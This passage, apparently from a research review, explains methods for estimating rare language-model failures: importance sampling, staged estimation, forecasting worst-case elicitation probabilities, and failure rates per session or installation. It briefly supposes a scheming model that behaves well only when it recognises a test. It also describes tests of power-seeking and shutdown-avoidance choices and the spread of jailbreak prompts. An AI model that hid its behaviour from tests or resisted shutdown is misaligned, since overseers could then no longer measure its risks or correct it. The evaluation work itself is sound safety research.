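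Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the best estimates. But unlike activation extrapolation, importance sampling requires finding some prompts that cause the failure, which is hopeless for the model that outputs hashes.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same set-up and reports that importance sampling often found no failing prompt for the rarest tokens, and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. Activation extrapolation tended to give overestimates, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Parulekar and Liu instead approach the failure in stages. For example, if one case in ten passes each stage, six stages are enough to reach a one-in-a-million event. Their method works with activations, so it doesn't have to search for prompts, but it relies on a simplified description of how activations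 are distributed.

The best method depended on how much each kind of error mattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the new method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method for the same reason.

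These experiments use tiny models and prompts that nobody would write. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method in stages to larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without needing access to their internals. It estimates the probability of extremely long answers and, in the open-weight models, extremely repetitive ones, with as few as 200 evaluations.

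Eshra and colleagues first have to define a distribution over prompts. They draw random numbers and turn them into strings of tokens using a second language model, which represents each token as a point in space. The choice of this second model substantially affects the results, so they say that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They also say that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every such distribution. That is a sensible test, but strings produced this way presumably look very little like what users type, so passing it under several of these distributions may be little evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

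According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's "deployment simulation" estimates how often models misbehave in realistic conversations, but the estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. So at present we seem to have precise estimates for artificial prompts but not for realistic ones.

Wu and Hilton also suggest a use for artificial distributions that don't need to be realistic. A scheming model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. A tester could construct a distribution that gives every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability, and estimate the probability of a catastrophic action. If any deployment input would cause the action, this probability is above zero, and the exact weights affect only its size. But it may be too small to distinguish from zero, like the 10^-94 probability of a 20-token phrase at the start of a random prompt.

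### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and ask what happens when there are many more queries. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability (its chance of producing the harmful behaviour) and use the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

The forecast relies on a regularity that was expected from the statistics of extreme values and then found in the data. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^-4. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so it would forecast a probability of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000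 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They tested two Claude models and the base versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

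They also forecast the probability of getting at least one harmful answer from up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role, such as helping with sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

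These results are encouraging but have important limits. Most of the misuse forecasts concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. The ten highest values can also differ a lot from one test set to another. The experiments cover at most a 1,000-fold increase, while a popular service handles billions of queries.

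Angell and colleagues address the first of these problems. They alter a model's activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for the alteration, as in importance sampling. This lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But the tester needs access to the model's weights, and the estimates depend on how well another model recognises harmful answers.

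They then used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst elicitation probabilities among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so different versions of the same request were probably in both groups. The result shows that forecasts can work for new wordings of familiar requests, but it is weaker evidence that they work for new kinds of requests.

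### Queries, sessions and installations

So far, we have counted single prompts or queries. A deployment can also mean a session, in which one user sends a series of queries, or an installation, such as a customer-service system that a company runs for a year. The share of deployments that fail depends on which of these we count and on how the failed queries are spread among them.

Suppose one query in 100,000 fails on average, each session has 20 queries, and each installation handles 5,000 sessions. We count a session or an installation as failing if at least one of its queries fails.

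| Unit | Failures occur independently | Failures come in runs of ten within a session | All failures are in 1% of installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Session | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| Installation | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |

A model might fail several times in a row if it makes a mistake early in a session and then builds on it. A badly configured tool might cause failures in only a few installations. The failure rate per query is the same in all three cases, so a test that measures only that rate can't distinguish them.

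Jones and colleagues calculate the probability of at least one failure from the elicitation probabilities of all the queries. We could do the same for a session or an installation, but the calculation assumes that the model's answers are independent of each other, given the queries. This is plausible for separate requests from different people, but in a conversation the next prompt contains the model's previous answer and depends on it. So replacing the model also changes the distribution of prompts, even if the users stay the same. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating how users would respond, but their experiments cover only single queries.

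An average failure rate also depends on whether it is taken over queries or customers. Suppose nine small customers each send 1,000 queries and see a failure rate of 1%, while one large customer sends 991,000 queries and sees 0.01%. The failure rate over all queries is about 0.02%, but the average of the ten customers' rates is about 0.9%. The developer could truthfully report either number. The first is better for predicting the total number of failures, and the second for telling a typical customer what to expect.

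The right unit therefore depends on the harm. For a wrong answer that the user can easily correct, the rate per query seems fine. If one failure spoils a whole task, the rate per session is more useful. If a single failure anywhere would be a disaster, the relevant number is the probability of at least one failure across all installations. Installations that run the same model share its flaws, and a faulty update could make them all fail at once, so we can't treat them as independent when we calculate this probability.

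### When use changes

The deployment distribution also changes over time. Suppose a model fails on 1% of tasks where it controls other software and on 0.01% of ordinary questions. If 1% of its tasks involve controlling software, the overall failure rate is about 0.02%. If that share grows to 50%, the overall rate rises to about 0.5%, about 25 times as high, although the model hasn't changed.

Jones and colleagues suggest using data from a trial with real users to make the test more realistic, but point out that this doesn't help with changes that happen later. They also note that people may start using a model in new settings because of what it can do, and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Attackers are especially hard to allow for. If someone publishes a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, the prompt's share of all queries could quickly rise a millionfold,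 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. No test of 10,000 prompts gives a useful bound for a change that large.

Developers can respond by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries the model receives, and updating the forecast of how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The developer then only has to assume that use will stay roughly the same until the next update, which is easier to defend than assuming the same for years. The assumption can still fail, and a new kind of query can cause harm before the developer has measured it.
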